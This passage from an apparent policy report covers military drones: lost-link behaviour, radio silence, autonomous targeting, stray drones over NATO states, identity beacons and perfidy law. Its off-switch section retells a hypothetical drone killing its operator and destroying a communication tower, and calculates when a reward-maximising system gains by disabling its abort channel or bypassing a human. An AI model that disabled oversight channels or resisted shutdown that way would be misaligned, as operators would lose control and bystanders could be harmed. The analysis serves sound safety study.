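where Pj and Ps are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dj and ds are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmit at the same power and stand 11 kilometres apart, with the drone flying straight from one to the other. Three kilometres out, the operator's signal is about seven times as strong as the jamming. Ten kilometres out, the jamming is 100 times as strong as the signal. An attack drone is therefore most likely to lose its link as it nears a defended target, which is also when a bystander or a surrendering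 soldier is most likely to need somebody to call it off.

Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth can block a signal even without enemy interference. A drone that dives on its target may drop behind a ridge and lose contact in the last seconds. Some drones communicate through an optical fibre that they trail behind them, so radio jamming does not affect the link, but the fibre can snap.

The platform can detect a failed link only indirectly, when messages stop arriving. The ground station typically sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and the drone's autopilot restarts a timer whenever one arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, the autopilot treats the link as lost and starts its *lost-link behaviour*, the response programmed before the flight.

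Declaring the link lost after too few missed heartbeats causes false alarms. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and interference destroys one in five at random. An autopilot with a limit of five missed heartbeats in a row will wrongly declare the link lost about once an hour. With a limit of ten, false alarms occur about once in 3,400 hours, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second will cover 200 metres before it reacts, instead of 100. Real interference comes in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than this.

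The timer also can't show why the messages stopped. Noise at the receiver suggests jamming, while a quiet receiver suggests a hill in the way, too much distance or a destroyed ground station. The link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer near the pilot may drown out the drone's video while the heartbeats still reach the drone, which then carries on as if the pilot could still see.

### What the platform does next

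Programmers often combine several lost-link behaviours. A drone might circle for two minutes to try to regain contact, then fly home, landing early if its battery runs low.

| Behaviour | Main military attraction | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | The link may come back | The craft may run out of fuel over people |
| Return | The owner keeps the craft | It may cross other people's territory, still armed |
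| Land or stop | The craft does not wander | Somebody may find live explosives |
| Continue | The attack may still succeed | Nobody can call it off |
| Self-destruct | The enemy can't capture it | The explosion or debris may hit people |

A civilian survey drone that loses communications is usually safest returning or landing. A weapon that returns can lead the enemy to the launch site or bring a live warhead back over friendly troops. Continuing the attack makes military sense if the target is fixed, such as an oil refinery, but much less if it is a vehicle, because the vehicle may have left and a bus may be in its place. US policy restricts which targets some weapons may attack after losing communications.

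Returning and loitering also depend on navigation, and an enemy who jams the control link will often jam satellite positioning as well. The drone then has to rely on its compass and motion sensors, and its position error grows with the distance it flies. A drone that flies 800 kilometres on a heading two degrees off ends up about 28 kilometres from where it should be.

The naval drone that drifted to Constanța in June 2026 shows that a lost link can endanger a port even when the owner gives a warning. The drone blew up at 10:30 a.m. about 500 metres from an oil terminal, around four hours after the Romanian defence ministry learned of it, according to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026). The authorities evacuated the port and moved more than 1,000 people off beaches. ABC News' *A maritime drone explodes at a Romanian Black Sea port* (2026) reports that Romanian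 forces had already cordoned off the area, and nobody was hurt.

The ministry's term, "self-detonated", could refer to a timer, a self-destruct programme or a damaged fuse. Whichever it was, the explosion happened in a port, hours after the loss of control. A self-destruct function protects outsiders only if it works early enough and in the right place. Treaty law has long similarly required some sea mines to become harmless once the side that laid them loses control of them.

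### Silence on orders

Armed forces practised emission control long before drones existed. In May 1941 the German battleship *Bismarck* shook off the British ships following it across the Atlantic. Its admiral, apparently unaware that the ship had escaped, sent long radio messages, and British listening stations took bearings on them. With help from these bearings, the British resumed the search and sank the ship two days later.

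Direction-finding works the same way against a small craft. Two stations, each ten kilometres from a drone and accurate to two degrees, can place it within about 350 metres if their bearings cross at a good angle. Any transmission is enough, even an encrypted one, because encryption hides a message's content but not its source. A craft that transmits can often be heard from much farther away than radar could detect it, because its signal only has to travel one way, while a radar signal has to travel out and back.

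A craft that transmits nothing can still listen, and a receiver gives away very little, so an operator can order silence and still send an abort. The operator then gets no confirmation that the abort arrived. A designer may also have the craft listen only at set times, to save power or reduce the risk of interference. A sea drone that listens every 30 minutes will receive an abort after 15 minutes on average. At 20 metres a second, it will have travelled 18 kilometres by then, and up to 36 if the abort was sent just after the drone last listened.

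A platform can also be silent to some people and not to others, as the American Reaper apparently was when the frigate *Hessen* fired at it in 2024. Armed forces rarely publish their rules for radio silence, so outsiders have no good estimate of how many drones are silent under orders. Ordered silence is at least easy to reverse if the craft's receiver still works, because the operator can switch a transponder back on.

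### Weapons that don't need the link

Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to have drones do the pilot's work themselves. The best-known figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

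In the simplest version, a pilot flies the drone towards the target and locks the software onto it. The software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the final approach, so a jammer near the target no longer defeats the attack. The distance at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in optimal conditions. If the link fails just after lock-on at one kilometre, a drone travelling at 20 metres a second flies for 50 seconds with nobody able to stop it.

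The figures measure *target engagement success*. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. The figures therefore don't measure how often a strike destroys its target or how often the target was the right one, so a drone that hit an ambulance mistaken for an army truck could count as a success.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. CSIS says the software makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a rise from 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, but a rise from 10 percent to the same range would be seven- to eightfold. The paper gives the ranges as approximate. They come from interviews, including some with people who sell the equipment, and not from a trial in which the same crews attacked the same kinds of target with and without the software.

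The paper also reports that Ukrainian forces can often use one or two drones per target where they used to need eight or nine. This is consistent with a large improvement, though the figure probably comes from the same people. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1/p drones on average for one success, which is between five and ten at the old rates and about 1.3 at the new ones.

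Even if the true gain were half as large, an army short of soldiers would find it hard to refuse. The software also shortens training, which can take as little as 30 minutes to a day. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year, so the practice was still rare when CSIS described it. CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack and could override the software, but an override needs a working link. The links to the quadcopters that reportedly flew in "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar were cut on purpose.

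When an autonomous weapon can complete its attack without contact, losing contact needn't trigger any lost-link behaviour. Its designers could still fit a receiver that accepts only an abort command. The military case for autonomy is that the attack should be able to continue if the link is lost, which doesn't require building the weapon without one.

### A drone that attacks the communication tower

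In 2023 a story spread widely about a US Air Force simulation in which a drone attacked its own side. Colonel Tucker Hamilton had told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone's software earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack. The software killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

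None of this happened, even in a simulation. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Losey and Demarest, 2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" and said the service had run no such tests. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it does describe the recognisable design mistake of rewarding a system for finishing a job and treating an order to stop as an obstacle.

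A short calculation shows when that mistake creates an incentive to close the channel. Suppose completing the mission is worth V to the system, an aborted mission is worth nothing, and there is a chance q that the operator will order an abort. "Worth" here only means the score that the designers told the software to maximise, so the argument requires no fear or wish to survive. If the system leaves the channel open, its expected score is (1 − q)V. If it closes the channel at a cost of c, it gets V − c. Closing pays when V − c is greater than (1 − q)V, which simplifies to

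qV > c

Suppose the mission is worth 100 points and the chance of an abort is 5 percent, so that qV, the expected loss from leaving the channel open, is 5 points. If closing the channel lowers the score by two points, the system's expected score is 98 with the channel closed and 95 with it open, so it does better to close it. If closing the channel lowers the score by ten points, the expected score with it closed is only 90, and the system does better to leave it open.

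Penalties can raise c, but a designer has to anticipate every way to close the channel. In Hamilton's story, the trainers penalized killing the operator, but destroying the tower still carried a smaller penalty. Another approach is to give an abort some value A, which changes the condition to q(V − A) > c. In the example, setting A at 80 points reduces the left side from 5 to 1. Since c is 2, the incentive to close the channel disappears.

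Raising A, the value of an abort, above V, the value of a completed mission, causes the opposite problem. The system then does best by provoking an abort, perhaps by heading for a friendly ship. If A equals V, it has no reason to prefer either outcome. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work that adjusted a system's goals in this way and at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

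### What uncertainty about human wishes changes

The calculation assumes that the system knows what the mission is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop that assumption by modeling a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth zero. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than E[U] or zero, and it is greater than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In that case, an abort order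 is evidence that the action was bad, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

Suppose a sea drone's software estimates a 90 percent chance that the ship ahead is an enemy warship and a 10 percent chance that it is a passenger ferry. Sinking the warship is worth 100 to the operator, and sinking the ferry is worth −500. Attacking at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40. If the operator can tell the two apart, waiting for the operator's decision has an expected value of 90, because the operator will approve an attack on the warship and stop one on the ferry.

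Operators make mistakes, however. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the ship is a warship, waiting is worth 90 − 140e, which beats attacking at once only if e is below about 36 percent. If the software is 99 percent sure that the ship is a warship, e has to be below about 5 percent. Confident software therefore has little reason to accept correction from a fallible person, even if its confidence is misplaced. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result, that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

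Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an under-confident machine is ineffective because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing. They also assume that the human is the machine's only source of information about what the action is worth. If the machine could learn this another way, it might do better to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide.

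The assumption that asking has no downside is also less likely to hold in war. Suppose the sea drone does nothing unless it receives an answer, and an answer gets through the jamming with probability r. Waiting for an operator who never errs is then worth 90r, which exceeds the 40 from attacking without asking only if r is above about 44 percent. On a badly jammed link, even software that fully shared its operator's aims would estimate that it does better to attack without asking. Asking would be worse still if the transmission exposed the drone.

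*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result can also fail when the machine knows things the human doesn't. In its example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Both versions are equally likely. Code written for the old version is worth 3 on the old system and minus 1 on the new one, while code written for the new version is worth minus 5 on the old system and 5 on the new one.

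If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average value of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy bypasses the person half the time, even though the person makes no mistakes and wants exactly what the assistant wants.

A drone whose camera shows more than its operator can see is in a similar position. One remedy is for the drone to tell the operator everything it has observed, since in the model a machine that can do this can always defer to a rational human. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, made the machine defer less often.

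### How far this applies to weapons in use

In tests, some current AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, while others have complied. There appears to be no public case of a fielded weapon closing its own control channel to avoid an abort.

Most of the software in today's drones probably couldn't decide to switch off a radio to prevent an abort. The inequality applies only to a system that can anticipate an abort, identify an action that would prevent it, and take that action. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies training small models on small datasets for separate tasks, such as recognising a vehicle or steering towards it. A model that outputs the position of a tank in a picture cannot make decisions about the radio.

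The risk would be greater in software that learned by trial and error to complete whole missions. If abort orders ended some of its training runs with a score of zero, it could learn to prefer valleys with poor reception because runs through them scored better, even if it had no concept of an operator. Engineers could check for this by running the same missions with and without abort orders and comparing the routes.

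The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because a drone that had avoided its operator in this way would look much like one that had flown into jamming. Investigators would need the drone's records to tell the difference, but weapons seldom survive their missions.

### Strays over other countries

People beneath a silent drone cannot distinguish these causes either. On 15 December 2025 Turkey sent F-16 fighters after an unidentified drone approaching from the Black Sea and shot it down. Yaylali (2025), in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*, reports that the drone's small size and weak radar echo made even its height and speed hard to establish. Turkish forces combined radar, cameras, electronic warfare equipment and early-warning platforms to confirm the track, and they also had to consider civilian air traffic.

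The missile that stopped the drone also destroyed much of the evidence about it, leaving only small fragments scattered over a wide area. Turkey did not publicly identify the owner. It told both Russia and Ukraine to be more careful, since a government can do little more when it doesn't know which of them to blame.

Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days in 2026, and that six had fallen on Estonian territory (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). One hit the chimney of a power plant. Herem listed route-programming mistakes, technical errors, and Russian jamming or gunfire as possible causes. Ukraine says it did not route drones through Estonia on purpose, and the wreckage gives no reason to doubt this.

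Ukraine used thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets over the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 percent strayed into Estonia. With so many flights, even a low error rate produces a steady number of strays. Estonian radars detect objects flying below 100 metres only intermittently, and in one case the authorities found wreckage without knowing when the drone had arrived. Herem said that being ready to shoot drones down around the clock would take more than 1,000 people.

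A drone's movements are a poor guide to what it will do next. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that on 1 September a drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva, and Estonia alerted its air defences and warned the public. The drone turned back towards Russia before reaching the border. A planned turn, an automatic return after losing its control link, or a jammed navigation system could have produced that track.

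Fighter jets cannot be relied on to stop a drone. In August they shot one down over north-eastern Latvia, whose armed forces blamed its arrival on Russian electronic warfare, according to Radio Svoboda (2026). But on the night of 10 November a drone crossed from Belarus into Lithuania, went on into Poland, came back, and flew north through the Kaunas region. Jets made two unsuccessful attempts to shoot it down, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). An official suggested that bad weather or concern about firing over the area might explain the failure, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026). One of the warnings that night covered the city of Kaunas, which has about 300,000 people, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia,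 Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

At 10:47 p.m. Belarus, Russia's ally, warned Lithuania that unidentified objects were heading for the border. The drone crossed about 13 minutes later, which left enough time to warn people and alert pilots. But Belarus was tracking a drone that another government had launched, so it could not tell Lithuania the drone's route, what warhead it carried or how to stop it.

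Sea drones can remain dangerous long after their missions have failed. Gatopoulos and Cook (2026), in *Greece says attack sea drone found on island is Ukrainian*, report that a fisherman on the Greek island of Lefkada found one in a coastal cave on 7 May 2026 and towed it close to a harbour. Officials identified it as a Ukrainian-made Magura, but it was not clear how it had reached Greek waters. According to MarineLink's *Fishermen Find Ukrainian-Made Naval Drone in Greek Island Cave* (2026), the officials' preliminary findings were that it had three detonators.

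## Proposals for mandatory identity beacons

The simplest way to let outsiders identify a drone is to make it broadcast its identity. Airliners, large merchant ships and many civilian drones already do this, under rules that governments wrote for peacetime, when operators usually want others to see their craft. Proposals for a wartime equivalent have to account for operators wanting to hide their craft from enemies who are looking for them.

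### What civil craft already broadcast

Aircraft use *ADS-B* (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast) to broadcast their position, which they usually get from satellites. The transmitter, ADS-B Out, sends it to air traffic controllers and anyone else with a receiver. A cockpit receiver, ADS-B In, can show pilots nearby traffic. The US regulation, eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, lists 19 items that each aircraft must broadcast, including its position, altitude, velocity, length and width, a 24-bit address, and whether the crew has declared an emergency. An airborne aircraft must send its position and velocity at least once a second. None of the 19 items lets a receiver check that the message is genuine. FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the US aviation regulator, lists the airspace where ADS-B Out is required, including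 the areas around major airports and most airspace above 10,000 feet.

Ships use the automatic identification system (AIS). The SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires it on passenger ships and on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage that make international voyages. A ship under way sends its nine-digit identity number, position, course and speed every two to ten seconds. Every six minutes it also sends its name, type and destination. AIS messages carry no authentication either, and the crew enters the destination by hand.

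The US Remote ID rule requires civilian drones to broadcast a message once a second over a short-range radio link, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, that a nearby phone can pick up. The message contains a serial number or temporary session number, the drone's position and speed, and the position of the control station or take-off point. Police can use the control station or take-off position to find a careless hobbyist, but on a battlefield the enemy could use it to aim artillery at the pilot.

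The US rule doesn't require drones to authenticate these broadcasts. *UAV Traffic Management* (Aissaoui, Deneuville and colleagues, 2022), a survey of drone communications, concludes that the position data drones broadcast to each other and to traffic managers needs authentication. It adds that internet security methods often don't suit small drones, which have little computing power and bandwidth.

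### Who may switch off

None of these rules binds armed forces the way it binds civilians. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation doesn't apply to military aircraft, although it obliges states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil ones. SOLAS exempts warships and naval auxiliaries from carrying AIS. The US Remote ID rule covers drones that owners have to register, and the armed forces don't have to register theirs.

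A 2010 US rule gave the military no general exemption from ADS-B. It required every aircraft with ADS-B Out to transmit at all times, although the Defense Department had raised security concerns. The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) let crews stop transmitting during sensitive defence, intelligence or law enforcement missions, because cheap receivers and public tracking websites now allowed anyone to follow a flight in real time. The FAA left each agency to judge which missions were sensitive, and expected that agencies would not use the exception routinely.

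In January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board has said that wider use of ADS-B could have prevented the accident (Daleo, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, 2026). On 7 December 2026 congressional negotiators announced a deal on a bill that would narrow the exception allowing aircraft to fly without transmitting ADS-B. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a release from the bill's co-sponsor, says the military had "exploited" the exception to fly near busy airports. The bill would end the exception for routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials, and would require annual compliance reviews for agencies that use it.

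A wartime beacon rule could fail in the same way. If armed forces decide for themselves when a beacon must be turned off, they can extend the exception to ordinary flights even in peacetime, and in war a commander can call nearly every flight sensitive.

Guidance from the International Maritime Organization allows a ship's master to turn off AIS, the ship's identity beacon, if leaving it on might endanger the ship. Many masters did so in the Red Sea during the Houthi attacks. Others left it on and typed "all Chinese crew", or a denial of any link with Israel, into the destination field. Neither precaution is reliable. A ship with its AIS off is still visible to radar and to people on shore, and recipients of a typed message can't tell whether it is true.

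### Why a broadcast is easy to forge

An ADS-B message on the main frequency is 112 bits long, including check digits that show whether noise has corrupted it. A forger can calculate the correct check digits as easily as an airliner's equipment can, so anyone with a programmable radio can copy a real aircraft's address or invent an aircraft. AIS messages can also be forged. In June 2021 AIS tracks showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while harbour webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa.

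A digital signature would stop this, but each 112-bit message carries only 56 bits of data. Even a compact 512-bit signature would need ten messages, on a frequency already crowded with signals from civil and military transponders.

Receivers can detect some false beacon signals by checking where they come from. Suppose a message gives a position 10 kilometres from one receiver and 40 kilometres from another. A genuine signal would reach the second receiver 100 microseconds after the first, the time radio waves take to travel the extra 30 kilometres. A forged signal sent from halfway between the receivers would reach both at the same time. A merchant ship on its own can't compare arrival times, but it can look for a radar echo at the reported position. Both checks expose a craft that doesn't exist or that broadcasts a false position, but not an attack boat that broadcasts its true position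 under a fishing boat's number.

### Announcing that a machine is autonomous

The broadcasts described so far identify a craft but not who or what is controlling it. Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a law to address this in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). The name comes from a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Walsh's law would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction with a person or another machine.

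Walsh calls this a summary of the law's intent and leaves the exact definition of "autonomous system" to its drafters. For cars, he suggests distinctive number plates or a flashing magenta light, and a radio broadcast of the car's location, velocity and autonomy. The main benefit would be predictability, since a driver who knows that software controls the car ahead can assume it will stop at a red light. The paper's other examples are virtual assistants, online poker and computer-written text, and it doesn't cover weapons. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) restates the rule and also applies it to cars.

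Carmakers adopted a version of the light. Li Auto began fitting turquoise lamps in 2022 and Mercedes followed a year later, according to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026). Regulators have since drafted different rules for them:

- **United States.** A draft from October 2026 would permit four to eight steady cyan lamps per car but not require them, as Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, reports. They would light only when the software is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road.
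- **China.** In July 2026 regulators stopped carmakers from putting the existing blue lamps on newly submitted models. In October they published a draft standard for blue-green ones, described in 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The lamps would switch on and off automatically with the self-driving system, and cars that only assist a human driver could not have them.
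- **United Nations.** A June draft of technical specifications, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would make front and rear lamps mandatory and prohibit manual switching. A later working draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, sets requirements only for vehicles whose makers choose to fit them.

Automatic switching stops a driver from using the lamp to signal falsely, but it works because a regulator can inspect the car. A government at war controls its own drones' software, and no regulator inspects it.

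A marker can also invite abuse. A Chinese standards institute warned that other drivers take advantage of cars showing the lamp by cutting in front of them or following too closely, according to *小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio (央广网). The report gives no figures, but the behaviour makes sense if drivers expect the software to give way. Similarly, soldiers who knew no human was watching through a drone's camera could try decoys that would fool software but not a person.

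A lamp would also be visible from far away. The international rules for ships' lights treat a 94-candela lamp as visible at six nautical miles on a clear night, and the June draft allows a car's front lamp up to 125 candela at night. Painted markings have the opposite problem of being readable only at close range. A person with normal eyesight can read letters ten centimetres high from about 70 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers in three and a half seconds.

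There appears to be no published proposal to apply Walsh's rule, or a lamp like those on cars, to weapons in combat. The closest, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), proposes that states register remotely operated weapons with a treaty body and keep sealed records of each attack, but neither measure would make the weapon look different to a bystander. *A next generation protective emblem* instead explores signs that would let an autonomous weapon recognise people it must not attack.

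Knowing that a weapon is autonomous would help some people in its path. A soldier trying to surrender could take cover instead of waving at a camera that no human is watching. But the soldier's comrades would also learn that jamming the control link was pointless, so the military using the weapon has a reason to keep the information from all of them.

### How enemies have used transponders

The main objection to a wartime beacon is that it guides the enemy to the craft, and there are good precedents for this. Late in the Second World War, British Mosquito night fighters carried a device called Perfectos, which sent a signal that triggered a reply from German identification sets. The reply gave the Mosquito crew the other aircraft's direction and range and confirmed that it was German. A German crew could protect itself by switching the set off, but then German anti-aircraft gunners might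 mistake the aircraft for an enemy bomber.

Many British bomber crews in the Second World War left their identification sets on over Germany because they wrongly believed that the signals interfered with searchlights. *Most Secret War*, the memoir of R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence, describes how German radar stations learned to trigger the sets and track the bombers.

In Vietnam, American fighters carried equipment called Combat Tree, which read the Soviet-made transponders on North Vietnamese MiGs. It could pick up a MiG's replies to North Vietnamese ground radars, so the American crew didn't have to transmit. Crews could already detect an aircraft at long range by radar, but they usually had to see it before firing in case it was American. On 10 May 1972, a flight of four F-4s that included Combat Tree aircraft fired at approaching MiG-21s before seeing them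 and shot down three. The replies helped the Americans mainly by identifying the aircraft as MiGs, which removed the doubt that had been protecting them.

These transponders transmitted only in reply to an interrogation signal, so a beacon that broadcasts every second would be even easier to exploit. The German sets replied to Perfectos because they couldn't distinguish genuine signals from false ones. Modern cryptography can solve that problem, but an enemy could still take a bearing on a reply to a genuine signal.

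The Chinese drone maker DJI sold police and airports a receiver called AeroScope that tracked DJI drones and their pilots. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when both sides were flying DJI drones, people feared that Russian forces would use AeroScope to find and attack Ukrainian pilots. *Locating drones in peace and war*, a MercatorNet commentary from that period, considered this likely but noted that it was unclear whether it had happened.

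The danger a beacon adds depends on what else the drone transmits. A piloted drone usually sends video throughout its flight, so an enemy with a direction-finder can already locate it, and a beacon mostly adds its identity. A drone that flies without a radio link may transmit nothing else, and a beacon would then be the only signal an enemy could detect, so the objection is strongest for autonomous craft.

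### Designs that reveal less

The craft could reduce the risk by replying only when queried, but deciding who may query it is difficult. If any merchant ship can, the enemy can buy the same equipment, while requiring a military key, as Mode 5 does, would leave merchant crews without a reply. A compromise would be to give each large ship its own digital certificate for signing queries, and to cancel misused certificates. An enemy would then need a stolen certificate, but a drone flying without a data link could not receive notice that its owner had cancelled one.

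An identity beacon could also work without its own transmitter, by reflecting the radio signal used to query it. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (Zeng, Wang and Liang, 2026) proposes "electronic license plates" of this kind for civilian aircraft at low altitude. Each plate is a *backscatter* device, which varies the reflection in a pattern that encodes a number. An enemy trying to read a plate on a military drone would have to transmit, revealing its own position, and a radar strong enough to read the plate might well have detected the drone anyway. But the plate would make a small drone easier to tell from birds or waves. Range is also limited, because the reflected signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, so reading a plate from twice as far away takes 16 times the power. A ship's crew who saw a craft on radar and got no reply would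 have reason to suspect cheating, although a broken plate would look the same.

A second approach is to transmit at such low power that only nearby craft can receive the signal. This mainly helps crews avoid collisions. Suppose a merchant ship's simple antenna can pick up a sea drone's beacon from 2 kilometres away. A drone approaching at 20 metres a second would cover that distance in 100 seconds, which may give the crew enough time to turn or call for help. Because the signal weakens with the square of the distance, an enemy whose receiving equipment is 100 times as sensitive can detect the same beacon from 20 kilometres, which gives nearly 17 minutes' warning. Lowering the power enough to cut the enemy's range to 2 kilometres would cut the merchant ship's to 200 metres, which leaves ten seconds. Low power therefore works only if the enemy has poor receivers or none nearby. Any crew close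 to a silent drone could detect a breach, but they might have only seconds to report it.

Another possibility is to broadcast an identity that only a neutral body can read. DJI suggested a civilian version in 2017. Anyone with the right receiver could pick up a drone's registration number, but only police and aviation regulators could look up its owner, according to Claims Journal (2017). A wartime version could use public-key cryptography:

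1. The state registers each drone's signature key with the neutral body.
2. The drone writes a message with its identity, the time and its position, and signs it.
3. The drone encrypts the message with the neutral body's public key and a fresh random number, so that no two broadcasts look alike.
4. A passing ship records the broadcast without being able to read it.
5. After an incident, a government sends the recording to the neutral body, which decrypts it and checks the signature.

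This would be most useful to a state like Bulgaria, which suspected Russia of the Black Sea attacks but couldn't prove it. An enemy that captured a drone would get only that drone's signature key and could not use it to read other broadcasts. The enemy could still take a bearing on the signal, which would be about 1,000 bits long, six times the length of an ordinary AIS position report. An attacker could also record one side's broadcast and replay it near a ship to frame that side. The signed time and position would expose a crude replay, but not one sent from the same place a few seconds later.

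The neutral body would be a target for intelligence services. Its key could be split among five states, so that any three could decrypt a message together but no single theft or bribe would be enough. The scheme would not detect a state that attacks with unregistered drones. Investigators would learn only that the attacking craft had broadcast nothing, which is already true of every attacking drone.

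Drones could also switch on their beacons only in shared sea lanes and near civil airports. This would protect the people most likely to meet a drone by accident. It would also make cheating easy to spot, because a radar contact without a beacon in these zones would mean either a violation or a fault. An autonomous incidents agreement could define the zones. A sea drone travelling at 20 metres a second would be exposed for only about three minutes while crossing a lane two nautical miles wide, but the enemy would still learn where and when it crossed and could estimate its course.

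This plan is technically weak because it relies on the drone knowing where it is. An enemy could transmit false satellite navigation signals to make a drone behave as if it were in a shipping lane and switch its beacon on in the middle of an attack. The plan also works poorly if the lane is itself the battlefield, as in the Strait of Hormuz or parts of the Black Sea, because attackers are unlikely to comply with a rule that makes them announce themselves just before striking.

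A sealed log requires no transmission to outsiders. In Gubrud and Altmann's design, the operator's console records the video and data the operator saw, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and commander, and the state keeps this record. A sealed device with published hardware and software, which they call a "glass box", calculates a *hash* of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of it. The box stores the hash with the time of the attack order, and inspectors from the treaty body periodically collect the hashes. A second glass box on the weapon records when the weapon fires. If the order's time stamp is earlier than the shot's, and the weapon's box holds the matching hash, a human command could have caused the shot.

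After a suspicious attack, the treaty body could ask for the record and compare it with the hash. Gubrud and Altmann argue that anyone who stole the stored codes would get only gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but each one comes with a time stamp, so a thief would learn how many attacks a state had made and when. That information would still be far less useful to an enemy than a live radio signal.

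The log would not help anyone in the drone's path, but a government could use it to show that a human ordered a strike or that a stray drone was an accident, since the adversary could check the claim. The log is useful only if investigators know which state to ask. Russia and Ukraine could each produce genuine records of other attacks, and neither set would show who sank the *Alfa Watan*. A weapon that flies into its target destroys its own glass box, leaving only the one on the console, and a fully autonomous weapon may have no console. Gubrud and Altmann designed the system to enforce a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so a missing record would be grounds for suspicion.

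The U.S. House of Representatives' *Military ADS-B Out Loophole Act* (2026), a draft law, proposed a simpler form of later disclosure. Agencies would have had to list every flight on which they switched ADS-B off for a sensitive mission, with the place, date, time, duration and type of mission. An auditor could compare the list with radar records to look for flights without ADS-B that an agency had left out. In wartime, normally only the force's own side would have both the list and the radar records.

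### When a false identity is perfidy

A state required to put beacons on its military platforms might program them with another party's identity. The law of armed conflict permits many kinds of deception, including camouflage, decoys and false information. It forbids *perfidy*, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines as inviting an enemy's confidence that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that confidence. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way, and lists pretending to be a civilian as an example of perfidy. It separately forbids using the flags or military emblems of neutral states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a ban on perfidy.

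The Protocol predates AIS and ADS-B, but its definition of perfidy depends on what the enemy is led to believe, so a false radio identity can qualify as easily as a false uniform. It is less clear whether an electronic code counts as a neutral "emblem". The first three digits of a ship's AIS number normally indicate its country of registration, so a false number can amount to a false claim of nationality.

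| Design | Possible deception | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reply on request | A drone gives a warship the coded reply of the warship's own side | Lawful ruse, if the code is purely military |
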